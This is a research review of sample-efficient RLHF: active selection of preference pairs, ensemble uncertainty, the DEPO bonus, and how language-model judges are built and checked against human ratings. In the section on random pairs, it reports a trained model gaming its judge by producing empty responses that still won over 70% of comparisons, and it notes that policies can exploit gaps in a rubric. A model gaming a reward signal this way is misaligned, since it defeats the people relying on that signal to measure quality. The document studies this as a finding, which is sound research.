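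The full method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF on 200,000, with the Gemini-based reward model as both annotator and judge. That model converted its two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then drew a choice at random with that probability. The team wanted a simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy so that its preferences would be hard to copy. However, the reward model being trained assumes that choices follow the same formula, which is exactly true of the simulator but only roughly true of people. The experiment also can't show whether people find the high-variance pairs unusually hard to judge.

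### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs?

The tenfold saving comes from comparing the full method with offline training, which differs in much more than the choice of pairs. Offline training labels only the initial model's responses, and it trains the policy on random pairs instead of the best and worst of 16 responses. Lanchantin and colleagues found a very large benefit from online DPO without active selection, so using fresh responses from the model as it trains probably accounts for much of the saving here too.

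Asghari and colleagues ran the right control. Their plain online method uses the nudge and the same training steps, but picks two of the 16 responses at random for comparison. The gap between it and the full method therefore measures fairly cleanly what choosing pairs adds. The full method did best, but they plot the curves and give a number only for the combined gain.

The periodic method is little help at this scale. It refreshed the policy only every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, so the first refresh had not happened by 20,000 choices.

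In earlier work from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) studied the reward model alone and kept the language model fixed. They reported high performance with far fewer queries. Their best rule, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible reward models at random and compares the response each one scores highest.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, have a better-isolated result, though for the choice of prompts. Their algorithm first decides whether a prompt needs an annotator at all. The policy writes 20 responses, and each member of an ensemble votes for its favourite. The disagreement score is

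$$-\sum_{j} \hat{p}_j \log \hat{p}_j$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of members that vote for response $j$. It is 0 if all members agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. Prompts with high scores go to the annotator. For the rest, the ensemble supplies the label itself, and these labels train the policy but never the reward model, which would otherwise learn from its own guesses. The algorithm also discards pairs that most members consider close to a tie. In the table above, it would drop pair A and keep B and C.

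As a control, the team sent the annotator the same proportion of prompts, chosen at random, and changed nothing else. Choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every budget they compared, over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Both versions used the ensemble to choose pairs within each prompt, so this experiment shows only the value of choosing prompts.

With 6,600 labels, AERO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 40.6%, as scored by an outside model judge. Online DPO with random pairs needed 38,400 labels to reach 40.5%. Part of this nearly sixfold saving comes from AERO having a reward model that can label extra pairs, which online DPO lacks. SEA, an earlier method that also has an ensemble, needed 27,300 labels to reach 44.4%, while AERO needed 18,300. These are single runs, and the annotator was a reward model that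 always gave the same answer to the same pair, so it was more consistent than people.

### Does the saving grow with more labels?

Asghari and colleagues project that 1 million choices with their method would match 1 billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. They did not run either experiment. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended it:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

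Here $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The curve gives a win rate of 50% at $n = a$ and approaches 100% as $n$ grows. At equal win rates, the equivalent number of offline choices grows as a power of $n$, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two values of $b$. The two published comparisons (20,000 with 200,000, and 1 million with 1 billion) imply an exponent of about 2.2. With an exponent of 1.8, the tenfold gain at 20,000 choices would grow to only about 230-fold at 1 million.

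The projection assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many choices as the training set provided, and that both methods would eventually win almost every comparison. Offline training may level off well before that, since its labels cover only the initial model's responses. Then no number of offline labels would match the other method, and a ratio of label counts would mean very little.

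A large saving in labels can also correspond to a small difference in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the reward gains well. If gains are proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels raises them by only 11%. On a curve that flat, any slightly better method will appear to save many labels.

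*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of using more prompts to train the policy levelled off. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and trained a 9-billion-parameter model against a fixed reward model. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy on mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Asghari and colleagues cite this older, more pessimistic paper as evidence that RLHF gains little from much more preference data, but the levelling off was in the benefit of more prompts, which is a slightly different matter.

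More data for the reward model did keep helping. With 40 solutions per question, accuracy on a mathematics test rose almost linearly as the number of questions grew to 11,000. For the same amount of data, new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. The labels in that experiment recorded whether an answer was right, so the result is weak evidence about human preferences. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

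### Random pairs are a strong baseline

The main negative result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They compared online DPO on random pairs and on actively selected pairs, with the same number of labels. They trained four models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback. Three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5 labeled the pairs.

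Active selection did not consistently beat random selection. It had the higher average win rate in six of twelve combinations of model and judge on the harmlessness prompts, and in three of nine on UltraFeedback. With GPT-5 models as judges, random pairs did better in all six combinations across the two sets of prompts, sometimes by a wide margin. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, the win rate over the starting model was 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones.

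Selection was also slow. Each cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. That is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels for almost nothing. But three extra minutes of computing per batch would be easy to justify if it saved even a few human labels, which cost a dollar or more each.

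Training sometimes severely damaged models despite high win rates. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on randomly chosen harmlessness pairs, with DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, as judge. It won 98% of comparisons, but its accuracy across seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. In one Gemma-2B run with a safety reward model, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70% because training had over-optimised the judge's score.

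Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may at least guard against such collapses. On harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, Gemma-2B lost 12.4 points of accuracy with random pairs and only 0.4 with selected ones. Their UltraFeedback results do not support this, since Llama-3.2-3B with the same judge gained 1.1 points with random pairs and lost 9.4 with selected ones. Each figure averages three runs, so a single collapse can produce a difference this large in either direction.

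The study includes no model above 7 billion parameters and tests only one selection rule. That rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, positive or negative. A large margin means that the policy already strongly favours one response, so the rule selects pairs on which the policy is confident, whereas an ensemble rule selects pairs on which its models disagree. The results are therefore weak evidence against the method of Asghari and colleagues.

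In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensemble disagreement on real human choices. They hid the labels of about 93,000 existing comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the algorithm considered 16 random pairs and revealed the label of one, up to 4,096 labels in total. Picking the pair with the highest ensemble variance did not significantly improve a 417-million-parameter reward model over picking at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

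The ensemble itself seems to have been the problem. In a second experiment, where Gleave and Irving knew the true probabilities, the ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with its errors. They suspect that members fine-tuned from the same language model are too alike. The fixed random networks in the DeepMind ensemble may help with this, although its members also share a base model. The test was also limited to choosing among existing pairs, as the paper acknowledges, whereas a system that writes new responses might find more informative ones.

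### Why do the studies disagree?

The most obvious conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold gain over offline training, while Oh and colleagues compare two online methods. Both results could be correct if most of the tenfold gain comes from online training.

A second difference is what the labels train. In online DPO, the policy trains directly on each labelled pair. Asghari and colleagues use the labels to improve a reward model, which then picks clearer examples for the policy. They also tried online training without a reward model, and it performed much worse.

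In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to the UltraFeedback prompts with 30 models, chose one pair per prompt by various rules, and had a language model label it. They then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Compared with random choice, choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse DPO model and a slightly better reward model, though the reward model's improvement was within the noise. Two rules that favor pairs with a large difference in quality did well for both. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest quality gap that the uncertainty allows. DRTS draws plausible reward models at random and pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another.

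The table shows these results alongside the others. Differences for Melikidze and colleagues are in percentage points. The DPO differences are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward model differences are on RewardBench 2.

| Study | What it chooses | What the labels train | Who labelled | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs with the most ensemble disagreement | Reward model, then policy | A reward model | Better, size not stated |
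| Singhal and colleagues | Prompts with the most ensemble disagreement | Reward model and policy | A reward model | Better at every budget compared |
| Oh and colleagues | Unpredictable prompts, then large implicit margins | Policy, by online DPO | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Most uncertain pairs | Policy, by DPO | A language model | 3.0 worse |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Most uncertain pairs | Reward model | A language model | 1.9 better, within noise |
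| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs with a large predicted gap | Policy, by DPO | A language model | 7.4 to 8.1 better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs with a large predicted gap | Reward model | A language model | 3.4 to 6.1 better |
| Gleave and Irving | Pairs with the most ensemble disagreement | Reward model | People | No significant gain |

With the large-gap rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs were enough for DPO to beat training on 60,000 random ones. The researchers also paired responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumed that the larger model's response was better. This used no labels, and DPO gained 13.7 points over the starting model, compared with 12.7 and 12.0 for the large-gap rules. A developer who wants clear contrasts for DPO may therefore not need an annotator. The same method worked poorly for reward models,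 which gained 10.0 points compared with 27.8 from random pairs, so human labels are harder to avoid there.

### Building uncertainty into the loss

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the choice of pairs alone and change the DPO objective. Their method, DEPO, gives the policy a bonus for responses unlike those already compared, so that a few unlucky early labels do not make it abandon a promising kind of response. Each pair has a feature vector $\psi$, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The bonus is

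$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and 99 past comparisons all pointed in one direction of the feature space, each with a vector of length 1. A new pair in that direction gets a bonus of $0.1\gamma$, while a pair at right angles to it gets $\gamma$, ten times as much.

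A reward model labelled responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds. After the third, DEPO had a win rate of 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 36.1% for online DPO and 40.1% for POPO, the best earlier method with an exploration bonus. On prompts like those used in training, with the training reward model as judge, the win rates were 74.1% for DEPO, 72.5% for online DPO and 73.2% for POPO. DEPO's win rate on these prompts was 68.9% after two rounds, below online DPO's after three. If each round uses the same number of labels, DEPO therefore needs less than a third fewer labels than online DPO to reach the same win rate on this measure.

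These gains are also unlikely to come from the uncertainty estimate. The practical version of the objective adds $b$ inside a logistic function, and under the default settings $b$ is about 0.02 for a typical pair. A shift that small changes the strength of the policy update by at most 2%. The paper tests bonus scales from 0.01 to 0.1 but doesn't test zero, which would show whether the estimate matters.

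### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would compare four versions of online training, combining either random or high-variance pairs with either direct DPO or a reward model. All four would use the same number of responses per prompt, and people would label the pairs. The experiment would mainly measure how many labels each version needs to reach a given win rate, with people other than the labelers judging the final responses. It should also measure benchmark accuracy, given the collapses that Oh and colleagues found.

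At a dollar per label, 20,000 labels for each of the four versions would cost 80,000 dollars, or 240,000 for three runs of each. The schedule is a bigger obstacle than the price. With updates after every 64 choices, each run would pause more than 300 times to wait for annotators, while the vendor in Lambert's example delivers labels weekly for six weeks. Researchers would first need to find out how much of the gain remains with larger, less frequent batches, which they can test in simulation.

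A cheaper first step is to repeat Gleave and Irving's test with a current model and a newer kind of ensemble. HelpSteer3-Preference already contains about 40,000 human-labelled items, so researchers could hide the labels and count how many they have to reveal to an algorithm.

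## How does a language model judge preferences?

A model judge reads a request and one or more responses, then writes a score or verdict that a program can extract. Setting one up takes only a capable language model and a prompt. Its accuracy depends on the criteria in the prompt, whether it reasons before deciding, and whether it has been trained to judge.

### One judgement, step by step

The judge prompts in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) consist of instructions, optional worked examples, the material to judge and a closing line that leads into the verdict. The invented example below has a similar layout, without worked examples.

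| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Compare two replies to a user's request. Explain your reasoning, then finish with a line that reads "Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B". |
| Criteria | Most important: does the reply do what the user asked, including any limit on length? Next: is it free of made-up details? Last: is it friendly? |
| Request | Write a two-sentence message telling my neighbour Ana that I can't water her plants this weekend. |
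| Reply A | Hi Ana, I'm sorry, but I can't water your plants this weekend. I hope you can find someone else. |
| Reply B | Hi Ana, I'm away this weekend, so I can't water your plants. I feel terrible about it! Shall I ask Tom downstairs to do it instead? |
| Judge's output | Reply A keeps to two sentences and gives the message clearly. Reply B is warmer and offers a solution, but it has three sentences, and the user never mentioned being away or a neighbour called Tom. Verdict: A |

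A program searches the judge's output for "Verdict:" and records the letter that follows. If it finds no valid letter, it records an error or runs the judge again. Such failures were already uncommon in 2023. In one test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the worst judge broke the format in 3.8% of cases and GPT-4 never did. Developers usually repeat the comparison with the replies in the opposite order, because the order can affect the verdict.

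Many people would prefer Reply B, and it could reasonably have won if the criteria had put friendliness first. Criteria can come from people, another model or the judge itself, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the last approach. Its judge first classifies a request as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes its own weighted criteria, justifies them and uses them to compare the responses. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution.

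### Comparing two responses or scoring one

The judge in the example is pairwise. A pointwise judge scores a single response, for example 7 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise judging requires many judgments when there are many candidates. Ranking ten responses to one prompt by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, or 90 with both orders, whereas scoring each response separately takes only ten judgments. But separate scores can miss small differences, and they may shift when the developer replaces the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a judge scoring one response alone relies on a poorly calibrated sense of quality, whereas a second response gives it something to compare against.

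In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pointwise and pairwise judges from the same Llama models on the same 22,000 preference pairs. They tested the judges on pairs of right and wrong answers, and counted a pairwise judge as correct only if it chose the right answer in both orders. At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge scored 53.8% and the pairwise judge 39.1%. But this measure is harder for pairwise judges, because one that guessed at random would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that gave random scores would be right nearly half the time.

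A fairer comparison averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and counts each pointwise tie as half right. On this measure, the small pairwise judge is 58.8% accurate and the small pointwise judge 58.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter judges, the figures are 72.6% and 71.9%. On a second benchmark, the pointwise judge was about 4 points ahead at the smaller size and about 2 points behind at the larger. The two methods therefore seem about equally accurate, but uncertainty appears as inconsistent verdicts in the pairwise judge and as ties in the pointwise judge. The small pairwise judge changed its verdict with the order in 37% of pairs, while the small pointwise judge gave equal scores in 9%.

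Pairwise judging works well for labelling preference pairs and measuring win rates, which only require deciding which of two responses is better. Pointwise judging works well for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every response, and for tracking one system's quality over time. A judge can also see all the responses at once and score each of them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a model that can judge this way.

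### The grading scale

A pointwise judge needs a scale, and *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The team compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation. The correlation is 1 when the scores are identical, and it falls if the two groups order the items differently or if one group consistently scores higher.

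The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others. The students agreed with one another slightly less on 0–10, so part of the lower correlation on that scale may come from them rather than the models.

The task and the judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for rating how similar two sentences are, but only 0.517 for MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions are closest to ordinary preference data. Across judges, it ranged from 0.596 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Contrary to the main result, agreement on MT-Bench was highest on the 0–10 scale, but with only 25 items per benchmark, that could easily be chance.

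A developer with no existing scale might as well use 0–5. Keeping the same scale throughout matters more, because the models' scores were not fully consistent across scales. On MT-Bench, the average correlation between one model's scores on the three scales was only 0.740.

### Ties and soft preferences

A pairwise judge can have "tie" as a third option, or the developer can declare a tie when swapping the order of the responses changes the verdict. A pointwise judge produces a tie when it gives two responses the same score, which happens often on whole-number scales. One remedy is to run the judge several times and add up the scores. Suppose four runs give one response 7, 8, 7 and 8, and another response 7, 7, 8 and 7. The first run alone is a tie, but the totals are 30 and 29. DeepSeek-GRM works this way, with up to 32 runs per judgement.

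Token probabilities give finer detail from a single run. Before a language model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lee and colleagues read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2", which stand for the two responses, and rescale them so that they add up to one:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.4 and −1.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.22. The remaining 0.11 belongs to other tokens, which the formula leaves out. The judge's preference for the first response is then 0.67 / 0.89, or 0.75. If the same response gets 0.55 when it appears second, averaging the two gives a soft preference of 0.65 to 0.35.

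A hard label would record only that the first response won, and a reward model trained on it could always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two scores. With the soft label of 0.65, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62, so the reward model learns only a mild preference from an uncertain judgment.

The same approach turns a pointwise score into an average. If a judge gives one response probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the scores 6, 7 and 8, the expected score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. A second response with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has an expected score of 6.8. Both responses would get a 7 if the judge gave only its most likely score, but the first has a higher expected score.

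When the judge reasons before giving a verdict, the verdict's token probability depends on the reasoning already written, so it leaves out the chance that another run would have led to the opposite verdict. Repeated runs capture that chance, and the two methods can be combined. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary prompted judge eight times, which raised its average accuracy from 67.0% to 67.6%. Weighting the eight verdicts by their token probabilities raised it to 68.1%.

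### How developers build judges

The simplest judge is a general model with a good prompt. It needs no training, costs less than a cent per label by Lambert's estimate, and lets the developer change the criteria at any time. Worked examples in the prompt can help, but the judge has to process them on every call. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, three examples raised the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%, and quadrupled the cost of each call.

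A developer with many judgements to make can instead fine-tune a smaller model. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 105,000 tasks and explain its scores, then trained models of 7 to 33 billion parameters to reproduce those judgements on 100,000 of the tasks. JudgeLM is fast because it writes its scores first and gives reasons only if needed. The smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or about 12,500 pairs per GPU-hour. JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 over 90% of the time, but since GPT-4 also supplied the training judgements, this mainly shows that a small model can reproduce a large model's judgements.

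Other recipes use labels to filter the teacher's output. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common versions. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitates only the teacher judgements that reached the right verdict. In DPO, the chosen response is a judgement with the right verdict and the rejected response is one with the wrong verdict.

Reinforcement learning removes the need for a teacher's explanations. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, a program checks each verdict against the label, and training makes the correct judgements likelier. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, so the judge is free to develop whatever reasoning leads to correct verdicts. Three judges from 2025 use this method with different preparation:

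- J1 needs no human labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model wrote an altered version of the prompt and answered that instead, which produced a response that was worse for the original prompt. Another 5,000 pairs contrast right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The reasoning usually runs to about 500 tokens for a pairwise judgement and 300 to 400 for a pointwise one.
- RM-R1 starts by imitating 8,700 explanations from stronger models, which were told the right verdict and asked to justify it. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs follows.
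- DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for the request at hand, criticises each response in light of them and gives scores from 1 to 10. It also begins by imitating successful judgements, some of which came from prompts that revealed the best response. Liu and colleagues noticed that these sometimes skipped the real analysis, especially on reasoning tasks, which is a possible weakness of RM-R1's explanations too.

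Each extra run of such a judge takes more compute, and a handful of runs is enough for most uses. For DeepSeek-GRM, increasing the runs from one to eight raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.9% to 70.6%, but increasing them to 32 added only another 0.4 points. Using a second reward model to discard poor judgements before the vote helped more, raising the eight-run accuracy to 72.0%. J1's larger version gained 0.8 points from 32 runs.

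### Do reasoning, rubrics and reference answers help?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on one set of small models, showing them every pair in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters on the four parts of RewardBench. The last column gives the computation relative to a plain prompt without reasoning.

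| Added to the plain prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| A rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| A reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

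Reasoning gave the largest gain, mostly on hard chat and reasoning tasks. The computation figure probably understates the price of reasoning, because providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Reasoning also doesn't make a very weak judge accurate. The 0.6-billion-parameter version stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even when it reasoned.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped mostly in mathematics and coding, while on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made judgments worse. In some of the failures, the judge's reasoning brought in considerations irrelevant to the request. The researchers therefore trained a router to use reasoning only for pairs where it is worth the extra computation. Larger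 judges gain less from reasoning because they already do better without it.

It is less clear that reasoning helps a judge predict what people like. Whitehouse and colleagues used a benchmark with two parts, one with right and wrong answers and another with about 10,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. J1 training raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 65.7% to 72.9% on the first part, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the human votes. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more on the votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%, but started much lower.

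Liu and colleagues made an even more direct comparison by training an ordinary reward model from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM, on all the compatible data. The ordinary model predicted 68.3% of the human votes, and DeepSeek-GRM predicted 64.7% with a single run. But DeepSeek-GRM averaged higher across all four benchmarks, 69.9% to 68.6%. RM-R1's advantage is similarly uneven. Its best version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best reward model without reasoning, but it was ahead on only one of them, where it did especially well on mathematics. A developer who wants to imitate human taste in ordinary conversation should therefore test a plain reward model before adding reasoning.

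Rubrics help most when the standard is a policy that someone can write down. In the table, the rubric beat reasoning on safety by almost 8 points. It defined a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests, so the judge didn't have to guess the policy. However, the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, so a general-purpose rubric would probably help less.

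Rubrics that the judge writes for itself are less dependable. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own principles slightly lowered its accuracy on hard chat, from 76.1% to 75.9%, while those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 64.0%. With a filtered set of GPT-4o's principles, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma 68.0%. But the filter kept only the principles that had led to the right verdict on that item, so these results show how much good principles could help, and a developer who doesn't have the right verdicts may not get the same gains. DeepSeek-GRM was trained to close this gap, and the trained model lost 2.4 points when it had to judge without writing principles. When a rubric supplies the reward for training, the policy can also learn to exploit what the rubric omits.

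Reference answers are useful when a question has a definite answer. In an early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements of mathematics answers. Asking it to reason first cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems by itself, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. A reference is riskier for a story or a piece of advice, because a good response can look nothing like it.

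### How fine-tuned judges age

Fine-tuning greatly improves small judge models. J1 training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%. But a fine-tuned judge learns from the responses of particular models, which are soon replaced.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect using math problems. They sorted models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong solution from the same model. They trained judges from three base models, each with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both.

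Every judge trained on the older responses did worse on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Some of that drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to detect. The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges become outdated, since it compares two judges on the same new responses. Judges trained on the newer responses were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than judges trained on the older ones. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the gain was never more than 2 points.

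Retraining changed accuracy on older responses only slightly, by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. For two of the three base models, an old judge given further DPO training on new responses judged those responses about as well as a new judge trained from scratch.

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points. Developers should therefore fine-tune a judge on the kinds of question it will be used for, and test it on questions that were not in its training data. This study took its labels from answer keys, so it doesn't measure how quickly a judge of human preferences goes out of date.

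### Adapting a judge to human ratings

*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) notes that full fine-tuning has to be repeated whenever the criteria, the subject area or the base model changes. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tried soft prompt tuning instead. They put 32 trainable vectors in front of the judge's written prompt and left the model unchanged. The vectors take the place of words but need not correspond to real ones. Training adjusts them so that the model gives a high probability to the score that people gave. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, there are about 131,000 values to train, compared with billions in the model.

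Three people rated each of 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the model judges' target was their rounded average. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. With a short rubric, some judges scored far below zero. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.539 on toxicity, partly because it reversed the scale, although the rubric defined 5 as non-toxic.

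Giving that judge the longer guideline written for the human annotators raised its alpha to 0.644, and soft prompt tuning raised it to 0.752. In this case, better instructions achieved most of the improvement without any training. The guideline had mixed effects on bias and personalisation, while tuning did better than the short rubric for all four models and all three qualities.

After tuning, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the human ratings better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GPT models, which had only the short rubric and no examples of how these people rated. Still, it shows that a small model tuned on one group's ratings can match that group's standards better than a stronger model given only a rubric. The toxicity vectors also helped on a separate dataset, where Qwen reached an alpha of 0.619. These results are all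 for scores of single replies, and the researchers did not test whether the tuned judges would choose the same reply as people when comparing two.

*Quantiles, Not Points* uses an even lighter method, which corrects the judge's scores after they are written. It matches percentiles, so if 30% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and 30% of human scores are 3 or lower, a 7 from the judge becomes a 3. This can correct a judge that is too generous or too harsh, but not one that ranks the wrong response higher, because the conversion never reverses the order of two scores.

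## How closely do model judges agree with people?

On open-ended questions, a strong model judge agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other. People often disagree, so the judge and a person still differ on many items. Agreement is much higher when there is a reference answer to check against, and much lower on fine-grained ratings of quality.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

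In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, a result that helped make model judges standard. Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, each with a follow-up. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed.

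The agreement rate here is the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The rate depends heavily on how ties are treated.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up question, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
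| Follow-up question, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |

Leaving out ties removes many of the hardest comparisons. On the first question, it left only 859 of the 1,343 votes. It can also make a weak judge look nearly as good as a strong one. With ties left out, an early version of Claude agreed with Chatbot Arena users 84% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. But Claude gave a clear verdict much less often than GPT-4, and with ties counted it agreed with users only 53% of the time, against 64% for GPT-4.

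### Correcting for chance

Two judges who both guess at random will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose a person and a model judge compare the same 100 pairs of responses:

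| | Judge prefers the first | Judge prefers the second |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers the first | 45 | 15 |
| Person prefers the second | 5 | 35 |

The person and the judge agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. The person prefers the first response 60% of the time and the judge 50% of the time. By chance, both would pick the first in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and the second in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the expected agreement, $p_e$, is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

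Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students judged whether a model's analysis of a court case contained each required step. The students agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so raters who said "yes" almost every time would have agreed about 96% of the time by chance. A low kappa can therefore mean that raters disagree or that nearly all the items have the same label. Readers need the agreement rate and the mix of labels to tell which.

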